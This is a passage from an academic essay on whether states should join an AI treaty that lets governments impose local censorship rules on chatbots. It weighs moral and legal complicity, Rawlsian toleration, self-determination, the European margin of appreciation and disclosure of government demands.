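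The AI treaty would also be a trade, in which frontier states get another government's promise not to build frontier AI, partly in return for letting it control what its residents can learn. On Wenar's reasoning, neither side is entitled to trade that control away. A right to suppress criticism would be worse than an ordinary bad bargain, because it could also prevent people from learning about the deal and opposing it. The comparison with oil fails in one respect, because an importer can often buy oil elsewhere, while a treaty that needs a particular state's chips under control cannot replace that state with another.

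Legal complicity is narrower than moral complicity. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act if the act would also be wrongful for the helper. The United States and Vietnam are both parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the United States might be liable if it made OpenAI suppress lawful criticism in Vietnam. The United Arab Emirates is not a party, so the same help there would not assist a breach of the Covenant, even though residents would lose just as much.

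The more the treaty made its founders take part in repression, the more blame they would deserve. They would be least involved if they only promised not to retaliate against foreign rules, more involved if they had to force companies to comply, and most involved if their own engineers trained a model to praise a ruler. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, warns that the power to govern AI becomes a tool of repression when a state has no commitment to rights, and gives China as an example. A treaty that enforced other governments' rules would give this power to states that can't build frontier models themselves.

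Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity comes in degrees, and that contributing to a wrong can still be the best available choice. A government could therefore be justified in accepting some censorship to prevent human extinction, provided it had tried less harmful inducements first.

### Toleration and local judgment

Some philosophers would object that the complicity argument treats every illiberal rule as a wrong. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argues that liberal societies should tolerate "decent" nonliberal peoples. His imaginary example, Kazanistan, favors one religion and reserves the highest offices for its followers. Rawls considers it decent because it is peaceful, respects basic human rights and consults the groups within it.

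Rawls suggests that his short list of basic rights covers Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which leaves out Article 19, on freedom of expression. A decent people could therefore limit speech more than the Covenant allows without losing the respect of liberal societies. Kok-Chor Tan and other critics object that Rawls tolerates governments at the expense of the dissenters living under them.

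Even so, Rawls offers little support for severe censorship. In what he calls a decent society, people must be able to express political dissent at some stage of consultation, and officials must give them a serious answer. A rule that kept blasphemy out of chatbots' answers might meet this requirement, but one that removed criticism of the government would not. Most of the authoritarian governments discussed so far would not qualify as decent, because they imprison critics whom Rawls would require them to consult.

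A simpler reply appeals to self-determination. The Covenant says that all peoples may freely pursue their cultural development, which supports local control over an AI model's language and values. But that right belongs to peoples, and a government that punishes dissent can't show that it expresses its people's choice. A state may also contain more than one people. Stanford HAI describes a Māori approach to data that emphasizes guardianship and community consent. A treaty right held by New Zealand would give the decision to its government, which might not share it with the Māori.

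The European Court of Human Rights has a more developed way of respecting local differences, the "margin of appreciation", which gives governments some latitude in deciding which restrictions their society needs. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the court upheld Britain's seizure of a schoolbook with frank advice about sex, although the book circulated freely in other European countries. Teaching material from UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, also says that states have some latitude in meeting their human rights obligations. The Human Rights Committee, however, refuses to apply the doctrine to freedom of expression.

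The two bodies disagree less about political speech. In *Otegi Mondragon v. Spain* (2011), the European court found that Spain had violated a Basque politician's rights by convicting him of insulting the king. It also ruled in 2017 that Russia's ban on promoting homosexuality to minors violated the European Convention, so an appeal to local morals doesn't always succeed. The margin could justify different national defaults on euthanasia or different limits on pornography, but not protecting rulers from criticism. It works only because a court can overrule the government, so an AI treaty that copied the margin without the court would lack the main safeguard.

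### Open rules and hidden ones

Companies already follow local censorship law, often without telling users, so without a treaty right, governments may simply press companies in private. A right that covered only published rules, and required a notice to users whenever a rule affected an answer, could be an improvement. OpenAI already promises such notices in its consumer products. According to the Oversight Board, Meta began telling users in 2024 when it had removed their content because of a government request. The Board wants AI developers to disclose government demands at every stage from training to deployment.

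If the rules were public, users could look for the missing information elsewhere, journalists could track the rules, and local courts could review them. The reaction to the Instagram block suggests that some people try harder to get information once they notice a government is withholding it. An open right could therefore make censorship harder than it is now, contrary to Premise 5.

This would happen only if open rules replaced hidden ones. A government could use the treaty for a few respectable rules and keep making private threats about the rest. It might also try to disable the notices. In 2012 Google began warning users in mainland China when a search term was likely to interrupt their connection. It dropped the warnings about six months later, after Chinese censors had worked to disable them. A treaty would need to require notices, forbid private demands, and suspend the right of any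 government caught making such demands.

A notice also can't justify suppression that would be unjustified without it. If a chatbot openly declines to discuss a minister's corruption, the rule behind the refusal still violates Article 19 in a country bound by it, and states that help enforce the rule are still complicit. Disclosure makes the most difference when a chatbot gives an official line, because users can then recognize it as advocacy. For rules on disputed moral questions, publication and review by an independent court would answer much of the objection, though not for someone who thinks adults should be able to read whatever they like.
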